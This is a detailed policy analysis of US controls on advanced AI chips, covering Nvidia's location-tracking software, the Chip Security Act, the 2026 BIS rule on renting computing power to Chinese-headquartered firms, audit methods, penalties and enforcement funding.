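In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. The tool can also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an *MIT Technology Review* investigation.

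On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. The software combines reply times with telemetry (technical readings that servers send about their condition) to assess whether the chips are at authorized locations.

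This is an advance because it moves the method from prototypes to paying customers. Young foreign cloud companies are a sensible group to start with, since Megaspeed was one. But 100,000 chips is not many, and Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more.

The requirement may also become harder to enforce after the first resale. Nvidia can impose conditions on a cloud provider that wants more chips, support or software. But a company that buys the provider's old servers may never deal with Nvidia, and a dealer who ships them to Shenzhen would have no reason to keep the reporting software running. If servers stop reporting, Nvidia could at least ask the provider what happened to them. BIS could strengthen the requirement by making continued reporting a condition of its resale licenses.

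Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it ran the servers and saw the results, because it would be checking its own customers and could lose sales if it found evidence of diversion. CSET therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks into a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025. As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it, that version would have required "chip security mechanisms" in advanced AI chips before export, and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

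The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved a more flexible text. It gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. Commerce can choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the approved site, as long as the techniques are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect.

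The text covers exports, re-exports and transfers of chips within a foreign country, so it applies to resales. If the Kuala Lumpur sale took place after Commerce issued its requirement, the twenty servers would need an accepted mechanism despite being several years old. A firmware update might be enough for H100s, since engineers have already built a rudimentary prototype of the delay method on that chip. The requirement would apparently not cover chips already abroad that never change hands.

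Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. This is a real danger in practice, because the sampling formula works only if the owner cannot predict which chips officials will check, and an owner with weeks of warning can prepare the site. Commerce could fix this by requiring unannounced visits in its regulations. Rehman also thinks a year is too long, but Commerce is free to act sooner.

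That committee passed the bill unanimously on March 26, 2026, in its latest vote as separate legislation. The vote only made the bill available to the full House, although BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes it as approval by Congress for a full House vote. Supporters then tried to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July, Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

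Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to including the three bills in the defense bill, and he agreed on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the defense bill's text, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote that same week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). On December 9, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described Congress as on track to pass the controls within days.

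This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If a bill has not passed both houses by then, its sponsors must reintroduce it and start over in committee. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a much better chance of passing as part of the defense bill than alone. The details could still differ from the March text. Negotiators softened another of the three bills, the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

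Under the March deadline, a law signed in late December 2026 would give Commerce until late December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Security and customer trust

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

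Nvidia's November requirement has since made it hard to argue that location verification is "infeasible", at least for recent chips in connected data centers. It is fairer to call it "untested", because software that works for cooperative customers has not yet been tried against many owners who are determined to fake their chips' location.

A second objection concerns security. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer argued that chips should have no backdoors (hidden ways in) or kill switches (ways to turn them off remotely), because hackers and hostile governments could use them too. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that location software needs neither. It says the software would confirm a chip's approximate region but could not reveal what model the chip was training or what data it was processing.

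That distinction accurately describes a narrow tool, but any new firmware that communicates with outside servers can contain mistakes, and a flaw in an update for a million chips would be serious. Independent security tests before release would reduce this risk. So would keeping the location function separate from the rest of the chip, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

The CAIS Action Fund points out that chip operators already track power consumption and temperature, and that companies like Nvidia collect more revealing operational data from their customers than the bill would require. A bank that already sends Nvidia such data would lose little more privacy by confirming that its servers are in Singapore, but the loss would be much greater for a customer that deliberately keeps its systems off the internet, such as a defense ministry. The CAIS Action Fund notes that the bill allows on-site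 audits for those customers instead, though audits are more intrusive in another way.

Distrust is harder to address with a technical fix. Customers may accept that today's software only reports a region and still worry about what a later update will do. That worry has some basis, since the 2024 IAPS report that proposed the method also mentioned that regulators might one day use other on-chip mechanisms to lock or slow down chips in restricted locations. Foreign governments may not want an American company, or an American agency behind it, to have that power over their data centers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, soon after US lawmakers proposed tracking chips.

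Congress could address part of this worry by banning the use of the location system to disable chips or inspect their workloads, and by letting customers' security experts examine the firmware. A buyer in Malaysia might also trust the system more if a third party ran the landmark servers and the Malaysian government could see the readings for chips in the country.

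## Covering rented computing

A location check can confirm that a rack of B200s is still in Johor, but the engineers using it may be in Beijing. They can rent the chips from a cloud provider, send their code and data, and download the results. If they train an AI model this way, they get the same model weights as they would from their own chips. The provider still owns every chip, so there is no buyer to check, no new owner to register and no shipment for customs to stop.

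Controls on sales make renting more attractive. Epoch AI estimates that a Chinese buyer on the gray market could be paying up to twice the manufacturer's price. Renting the same chip in Malaysia cost the market rate and was usually legal until November 2026.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that shipping a server abroad, sending source code and offering software for download were all exports. But a foreigner who ran a program on an American company's server received nothing that BIS controlled, as long as the user could not download the software and got no code, license key or controlled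 technology.

That position is reasonable if the worry is that someone will copy a sensitive item or take it apart. It fits badly with controls meant to limit how much AI computing Chinese companies can do. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2023, "We cannot let China get these chips, period," as quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But Chinese companies could use the chips without getting them, by renting access to them.

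Even under the older position, BIS warned in May 2025 that an exporter might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese customers with military-intelligence or weapons purposes. Ordinary commercial renting remained lawful.

### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the anchor customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware that Aolani Cloud has in Malaysia. It also reportedly accounts for nearly 70 percent of the business of another operator, DayOne. Alibaba plans to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, south of Kuala Lumpur, backed by the American investment company BlackRock. These details come from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Parekh summarizes. Industry leaders expect Chinese demand could make Malaysia's data-center hub second only to Virginia's in size.

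Aolani, a single lawful provider, has hardware worth about as much as the servers in the Super Micro indictment. At similar prices, that would be about 80,000 chips.

No public source gives a total for the chips that Chinese companies rent. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion in revenue from China for the six months through July 2026, about 7 percent of its sales. Culper Research estimates that China accounted for more than 20 percent of the previous fiscal year's revenue if customers outside China count too. Culper is a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, so its estimate calls for some caution.

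BIS's enforcement staff began identifying where Chinese companies rented chips in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). They listed countries with black markets that send chips to China and, separately, countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that scored nearly as high as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Remote use was generally lawful at the time, so any offense probably lay in how someone had acquired the chips.

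### What section 744.24 covers

The November 2026 rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a license if they know it is for a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS put the license requirement on the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the older position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

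A resale can therefore need a license because of who will use the data center, wherever it is. In the earlier example, a Malaysian company could sell 512 used H100s to a firm in Japan without a US license. But if that firm rented enough computing power to Chinese companies, the seller would need a license, even though Japan is on none of the destination lists. American cloud companies are not exempt from this rule, because the exclusion for American buyers, which Stan says depends on monthly reports, applies only to the five-country requirement.

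Access can be direct or indirect, so a Chinese company that rents through a middleman still counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, so a data center in São Paulo that runs a Chinese company's chatbot for Brazilian users would apparently count too.

BIS also made it harder to avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign equipment. Morrison Foerster explains that the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts does not apply under § 744.24, so the seller has to account for the American chips inside the product.

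BIS will review applications to rent out computing case by case, but it will normally refuse applications to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Renting therefore keeps some of its advantage over buying, even where both need a license.

### The threshold in chips

The requirement applies when Chinese-headquartered customers have access to more than 12 million TPP. A much larger data center can stay outside the rule if its other customers use the rest of its capacity.

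Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. This gives a TPP of about 36,000 (4,500 × 8). The table shows how many chips of each model it takes to exceed the threshold.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
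| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The new threshold is about 1.5 percent of that quota.

TPP measures speed, so a customer who stays below the threshold can still do a lot of computing by renting for longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 757 H100s, just under the threshold, the same work would take about five months. Leading models now need far more computing than V3 did, so the threshold mainly limits the largest projects.

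### Three sites and two customers

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", so a provider can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a Singapore cloud provider has three linked sites with 4,500 H100s in all. One of its customers is a video company in Hangzhou. Another is a Singapore software firm whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

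| Site | All H100s | Video company | Software firm | TPP for both customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 2,000 | 300 | 100 | 6.3 million |
| Bangkok | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | 4.0 million |
| Osaka | 1,500 | 0 | 150 | 2.4 million |
| Total | 4,500 | 450 | 350 | 12.7 million |

The three sites exceed the threshold only when combined. The outcome also depends on whether BIS adds the two customers together. The video company has access to 7.1 million TPP and the software firm to 5.5 million, so neither would trigger the requirement alone. The rule's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, which supports either reading. BIS should settle the question in the final rule. Until then, a careful provider would add its Chinese-headquartered customers together.

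If the provider is over the threshold, customers with no link to China are also affected. The license requirement covers advanced chips for use in a data center that provides the computing power, and the three sites count as one data center. If a Japanese bank asked for 200 new B200s at Osaka, the provider's supplier would need a US license to deliver them.

The provider could get back below the threshold by renting its Chinese customers 43 fewer chips, or by disconnecting Osaka from the other two sites, which would leave 10.3 million TPP at Johor and Bangkok. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers. Disconnecting a site serves part of BIS's purpose, because it makes it harder to use all the chips for one large training run. But both customers would still have as many chips as before and could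 keep running finished models on them.

### Changes after the sale

A data center's customers can change after a chip seller has asked about them, so Section 744.24 also applies to later changes of use. If a data center bought its chips lawfully and then starts providing a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a license. This applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original export, so the rule covers buyers of used servers as well as Nvidia's own customers.

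A provider can cross the threshold without signing a new customer. Replacing 500 H100s with 500 B200s raises a customer's access from 7.9 million TPP to 18 million. A Chinese company might also buy one of the provider's existing customers, which would then have a Chinese ultimate parent. Providers need contracts that require customers to report a change of ownership promptly, and they need to calculate a customer's total TPP before each upgrade rather than once a year.

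Chip sellers are less able to notice such changes. A dealer who sells 64 servers to a cloud company can ask about its customers at the time of sale, but will probably never hear about customers it signs later. Whoever makes a later change must get the license for it, which seems fair.

### Recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasons that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommending videos.

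In the three-site example, suppose the video company uses 200 of its 450 H100s for recommendations. If the provider can exclude those 200, it counts only 600 chips for its Chinese customers, totaling 9.5 million TPP, and needs no license.

The exception is hard to police because the same chips can do other work. A customer could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. Some companies also use large language models to make recommendations, so the two uses can overlap. A provider could give recommendation work its own servers, require the customer to certify what runs on them, and watch for patterns of power and network use that look like a large training run. These measures would not prove what the customer is computing, but a customer who certified falsely would be responsible for the deception.

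### Services that were already running

Data centers that were over the threshold before the rule came out must obtain a license within 90 days to continue the service. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. Applying by then is not enough, because providers must have the license by the deadline and BIS's review can itself take 90 days. A provider that spends a month finding out who owns its customers and applies on December 19 might not get a decision until mid-March. BIS could let anyone who applied on time continue until it decides.

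A provider that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That is an odd penalty if continuing the service is itself a violation, since the EAR already provide for fines. It may mean that BIS is less sure of its power over chips that arrived lawfully and that the same customer still uses for the same work. Nobody has shipped anything and the use has not changed, so it is hard to identify a transfer.

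The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". A provider could argue that it built its business on statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. The government could reply that those opinions concerned computing services, while sales of chips for Chinese-headquartered companies had needed a license since 2023. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

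The provider's argument is stronger if it chose, owned and ran the chips and rented them to several customers than if a Chinese company selected the hardware, paid for it in advance and had exclusive use of it for the chips' whole working life. In the second case, an official could reasonably say that the Chinese company was the real end user from the start. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing which facts it considers decisive.

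Companies are already acting without waiting for an answer. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean news report that Nvidia had told the companies that make its AI servers to stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that customers have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule.

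If the reported sales go ahead, a control on renting will have caused many resales. Many of the chips are in countries where a sale to another local company now needs a license too. An operator in a hurry to repay its bank might not check the buyer carefully, so BIS has good reason to handle these license applications quickly.

### Customers behind other customers

The simplest way around § 744.24 is to rent through another company. A lab in Beijing could pay a Singapore firm, which rents 1,000 H100s from the provider and passes on the login details. The provider sees a Singapore customer with Singapore owners. The rule covers indirect access, but the license requirement depends on "knowledge", so the provider may not be liable if it asked sensible questions and the firm lied.

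The ownership checks the rule requires will reveal a Chinese parent company but not an independent middleman linked to China by contract rather than shareholding. The provider also has to ask whether the customer will pass the computing power on, and to whom. For licensed H200 sales, BIS already expects the Chinese buyer to run "rigorous" customer checks that keep out unauthorized remote users, according to the Federal Register notice. BIS could attach the same condition to licenses under § 744.24, along with a ban on subletting without the provider's consent.

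A Chinese company can also split its rentals among several providers. If it rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies, it has the use of 2,100 chips, or 33 million TPP in total, but each provider is below the threshold. This need not involve any lying, and it may not break the rule as worded.

Splitting demand works better for answering users' questions than for training large models. Each question can go to a different site, but training requires chips to exchange data constantly, which is slow between distant buildings. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may train their models in China and run them overseas. Splitting would make the overseas part fairly easy.

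BIS could detect the practice if providers had to report large customers headquartered in China, starting well below the licensing threshold. With a reporting threshold of 3 million TPP, or about 190 H100s, BIS would have seen all three of the contracts above. Reporting would add little work for a provider that already checks its customers' ownership.

### Auditing the capacity a provider sells

A provider can leave a customer out of its records, but serving that customer still uses computing capacity. A compute provisioning audit looks for this hidden use by comparing the capacity a provider has with the capacity it can account for.

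Suppose the provider's Johor site has 2,000 H100s. In a 30-day month, they supply 1.44 million chip-hours (2,000 × 720). The auditor adds up the provider's records:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Invoices to named customers | 900,000 |
| The provider's own work | 150,000 |
| Repairs and recorded idle time | 140,000 |
| Unexplained | 250,000 |
| Total | 1,440,000 |

The unexplained time equals 347 H100s running all month. The provider might say the chips were idle and nobody recorded it. The auditor can check this against the electricity meter, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 347 busy H100s would use about 430 kilowatts.

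The audit depends on knowing how many chips the site has, so it works best with a registry and inspections. It is better at catching hidden use than at catching customers who use false names. If the Singapore middleman pays its bills, all 1,000 of its chips appear under "invoices to named customers" and the totals match. For large customers, the auditor should therefore check who ultimately pays, where the logins come from and whether the customer has any visible need for so much computing. Users can disguise where they log in from, so payment records are probably better evidence than login locations.

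Auditors would see customer names and volumes but would not need to see customers' data or models. The names and volumes are trade secrets, so BIS would have to limit who receives the full report. Accredited auditors, whom Avellar and Grunewald propose using to check chip buyers, could do this work in countries where BIS has few staff.

According to Parekh, Nvidia has already asked cloud partners outside China to cap their share of Chinese customers, at a level that has varied between 30 and 49 percent, and to remove managers and investors who are from China. A 30 percent cap would let a provider with 1,000 H100s rent 300 of them to Chinese customers, well below BIS's threshold, but it would let a provider with 10,000 rent out 3,000, about four times the threshold. A percentage cap therefore limits a provider's dependence on Chinese customers but still lets the largest providers serve the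 largest Chinese projects.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Section 744.24 applies to transfers of chips, so it misses rentals that involve no such transfer. The clearest gap is in the United States, where Nvidia can deliver chips to a data center in Texas without exporting anything. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data center in the country and use it from abroad. A rule that covers data centers in Johor and Osaka but not Dallas is hard to defend to Malaysia or Japan. American officials can inspect the Dallas site much more easily, but a customer in China gets the same computing power from any of the three.

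BIS also built its powers around the movement of physical goods. Before the November rule, Stanciuc reported that it was unclear whether the agency could police cloud-computing deals at all. The Remote Access Security Act would settle this by giving BIS authority over remote access. The bill would not ban any remote access until BIS wrote rules under it, although Parekh describes it as barring remote access.

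The House has passed the bill, but it will lapse unless the Senate passes it by January 3, 2027. Nanos and colleagues still counted it as pending legislation on December 4, 2026. Stanciuc thinks Nvidia and other chip companies are likely to fight any limit on access to overseas data centers.

The November rule makes the bill less urgent, since BIS can now regulate most large overseas data centers through the chips they buy. The bill would still help with rentals inside the United States and with older chips whose use has not changed. It would also let BIS write a rule about the service a customer receives, which would be simpler than deciding whether a data center's change of customers amounts to a transfer of its chips.

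### Favoring rental over sale

The opposite policy would encourage Chinese companies to rent advanced chips instead of buying them. Officials can't reach a chip once it is in Shenzhen, but a chip in a large data center in Johor stays in a known building with a known owner, where they can send an inspector, read the meter and compare invoices. If relations with China worsen, the provider can end the service within minutes. Renting also leaves fewer resales to control, because customers can't resell chips they don't own.

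Renting may also take customers away from smugglers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China despite the controls. If Chinese companies lose access to rented chips, some will use Huawei's instead and some will turn to the gray market, which American officials cannot monitor. An Nvidia representative made a commercial version of this argument to *The Wall Street Journal*: "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide."

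A provider that cuts off a customer's access cannot take back what the customer has already computed. A lab that rents several thousand B200s for three months can download its finished model on the last day and keep it after the service ends. The provider normally can't tell from its invoices whether the customer trained a shopping assistant or a tool for cyberattacks. Renting also gives Chinese companies access to chips, such as the B200, that the US government won't let them buy.

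The better policy therefore depends on what the customer wants to do with the chips. There is a good case for rental when customers run finished models, because they need the service every day and officials can stop it at any time. Rental also suits a government that is mainly worried about China building up its own stock of chips. For training advanced models, the control has to come before the work starts, so § 744.24 is right to require a license. Both policies assume that the provider is honest and open to inspection. Megaspeed, for example, was a cloud company, and a preference for rental would have given it a respectable reason to import as many chips as it wanted.

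Under its case-by-case review, BIS could grant six-month licenses to large, audited data centers that run models for Chinese customers, and refuse licenses to those that want to train models for them. Auditors would have to distinguish training models from running them. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day, so power and network records would often show the difference. A customer that knew what the auditors were looking for could disguise some training as ordinary use, but doing so would slow the training down.

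## Punishing violations and working with other governments

Inspectors and auditors can find signs of a violation, such as an empty rack or unexplained computing time, but only a government can punish the violator. Suppose BIS licensed the sale of the twenty used H100 servers to the firm across town, and in June 2027 an inspector finds that the servers are gone.

BIS would start by asking the firm where the chips went. The EAR require companies, including foreign ones that re-export or transfer American chips, to keep their transaction records for five years. Moving the chips to another building would probably break no rule unless the firm's license set a location. But selling them without a license would be a violation, even if they never left Kuala Lumpur.

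BIS can then respond in several ways, and can combine them.

| Response | What officials need | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A violation, usually without proof of fault | A fine, which BIS can impose itself |
| Criminal charge | Proof in court that the violation was willful | Prison and fines |
| Denial order | A violation or conviction; for a temporary order, signs that a violation is imminent | The company may not deal in goods under the EAR, and others may not supply it |
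| Entity List | Specific facts suggesting a significant risk | Suppliers need a license, which officials may normally refuse |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, limits the civil penalty to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 figure to about $374,000 by 2025. The criminal maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. Prosecutors have also added smuggling and money-laundering counts, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

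Adding a company to the Entity List requires the least proof. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can do so without public notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The companies added in November 2026 included Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which news reports identify as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues.

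Even when the procedure is easy, BIS can act slowly. It listed Megaspeed 17 months after its agents checked the company's premises. According to news reports described in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025, and it delayed the listing. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments objected to "inaccurate information" and said the Justice Department had taken the lead after the check. They did not explain why Megaspeed had not yet been listed.

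### From offense to charge

Charges usually come more than a year after the alleged conduct begins. The table uses the dates that prosecutors have given.

| Case | Alleged conduct began | First public charges | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | September 2023 | November 2025 | 26 months |
| Singapore servers | November 2023 | February 2025 | 15 months |
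| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 | December 2025 | 14 months |

Prosecutors say the operators of Janford Realtor, which dealt in chips despite its name, sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. Hao Global labeled its H100s and H200s as "adapter modules", among other things. Dennis counts eleven people charged in four federal cases between November 2025 and October 2026, involving about $974 million in goods and payments.

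Diverted chips keep working while investigators trace payments and find witnesses. A server diverted at the start of the Super Micro scheme could have run for 29 months before the first charge. If its price fell by 2 percent a month, it would have lost 44 percent of its value by then. Even a conviction cannot recover the AI models trained on the server.

### When diversion pays

Whether penalties deter a reseller depends on the profit, the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. If the seller keeps the proceeds when caught, then

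expected extra profit = *G* − *pF*

where *G* is the extra profit from diverting a server instead of selling it lawfully, *F* is the penalty and *p* is the chance of paying it. Diversion stops being profitable when *p* is greater than *G*/*F*.

Suppose the Kuala Lumpur company can lawfully sell a used H100 server for $120,000, or $15,000 a chip. A buyer in China offers one and a half times as much, $180,000, but the broker, freight and false papers would cost $20,000, so the company would make an extra $40,000. The maximum civil penalty is $374,000, because that fixed amount is larger than twice the value of the transaction ($360,000). A company that cares only about its average profit would divert the server if its chance of paying that penalty was below about 11 percent (40,000 ÷ 374,000).

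The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Price in China | Penalty actually paid if caught | Extra profit | Detection rate that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the lawful price | $374,000 | $40,000 | 11 percent |
| 2 times | $480,000 | $100,000 | 21 percent |
| 1.5 times | $187,000 (half the maximum) | $40,000 | 21 percent |
| 2 times | $240,000 (half the maximum) | $100,000 | 42 percent |
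| 1.5 times | $50,000 (all the seller has) | $40,000 | 80 percent |
| 1.5 times | $20,000 (all the seller has) | $40,000 | None |

Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators had noticed about a quarter of smuggled chips. That rate would be enough to make violations unprofitable in the first three rows if every detected case led to the full penalty, but officials do not fine everyone they notice. If they collect the full penalty in a third of detected cases, the chance of paying it is only about 8 percent, and the company in the first row still makes about $9,000 a server on average.

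Higher fines would do little to deter a shell company with no assets to seize. If Congress doubled the maximum penalty, the last two rows of the table would not change. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people the authorities can arrest.

A better approach is to make each discovery lead to others. Suppose the company diverts all twenty servers, and finding any one of them exposes the whole deal. Officials then need an 11 percent chance of discovering the deal, which takes only about a 0.6 percent chance of finding each server (1 − 0.994^20 ≈ 0.11). This is perhaps the best economic argument for a chip registry, because it would let investigators connect one recovered server to the seller's other sales.

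The joint statement from the Commerce Department and the US Department of Justice reports an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties over the Biden administration, across all export-control cases, but gives no amounts. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so eighteen times the previous administration's total would be more than $5 billion. The statement's figure is presumably based on something narrower than the two administrations' totals, and it does not show how often chip resellers pay penalties.

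### BIS's budget and staff

Finding more diverted servers takes people and money. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The House bill would provide the full amount, an increase of $215 million, or 91.5 percent, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. That implies a 2026 budget of about $235 million. The committee approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 28. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide $414.2 million.

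Neither bill had become law by early December. The government was running on a stopgap funding law due to expire on December 11, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Such laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's budget, so BIS has had to start enforcing the November 2026 rule without the increase.

Congress may not approve the committees' figures, either. For fiscal 2026, a House bill proposed $303 million for BIS, $112 million more than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Judging from the House summary for 2027, BIS received an increase of only about $44 million.

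Recent figures for staff abroad are harder to find. In the early 2020s, BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted overseas and completed somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year. The checks covered all the goods it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If BIS devoted a tenth of 1,000 checks to AI chips, it could make 100 visits a year worldwide. Malaysia alone had 55 operating data centers in November 2026, so checking each twice a year would take 110 visits.

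### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors do much of this work, as well as the buyer checks. Companies would pay for the audits, perhaps as a condition of a license. If each of Malaysia's 55 data centers had two audits a year at $50,000 each, the industry would pay $5.5 million a year. BIS could recheck a tenth of the audits with 11 visits.

A Malaysian audit firm would also have some practical advantages over an American official. It knows the local language and company law, and a data center can let it in by contract, without negotiation between governments. It might also be able to compare records across several clients, if they allow it.

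Auditors can't impose fines or compel anyone to answer questions, so BIS still needs investigators to act on their reports. If BIS doubled the number of audits without hiring more investigators, it might only collect warnings that nobody reads. A company that plans to smuggle also has no reason to hire an auditor unless it needs a license or more chips. Accredited auditors would therefore help most with established data centers, leaving BIS's own staff more time for small dealers and companies that file nothing.

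### Rewards for informers

An employee may know that chips are being diverted long before an auditor does. Singapore's server investigation began with an anonymous tip. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist recommended paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*.

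The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a program to reward people who report violations. The House version would pay informers 10 to 30 percent of a collected fine of more than $1 million, accept tips from people who are not US citizens, and let informers sue employers who retaliate, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The rewards would come from a fund for the program.

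If the company that diverted twenty servers paid the maximum civil penalty for each, the total would be about $7.5 million and the informer could receive between $750,000 and $2.2 million, which would tempt many warehouse managers. An informer who reported a single server would get nothing, because a $374,000 fine is below the $1 million threshold.

The reward also depends on BIS collecting the fine. An employee of Super Micro or Dell could expect payment if the company was guilty, but someone at a bankrupt dealer in Penang could not. The right to sue over retaliation would be of little use against a Malaysian employer with no business in the United States. BIS could make the program more useful abroad by paying smaller fixed rewards for tips that lead to recovered chips or a criminal conviction, even if no one pays a fine.

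Grunewald and Fist also propose letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. They note that in 2022 citizens brought about 70 percent of cases under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, and that these cases produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered. The comparison is encouraging for cases against American exporters but weaker for foreign resellers, because most companies that defraud the US government do business with it and have assets that US courts can reach.

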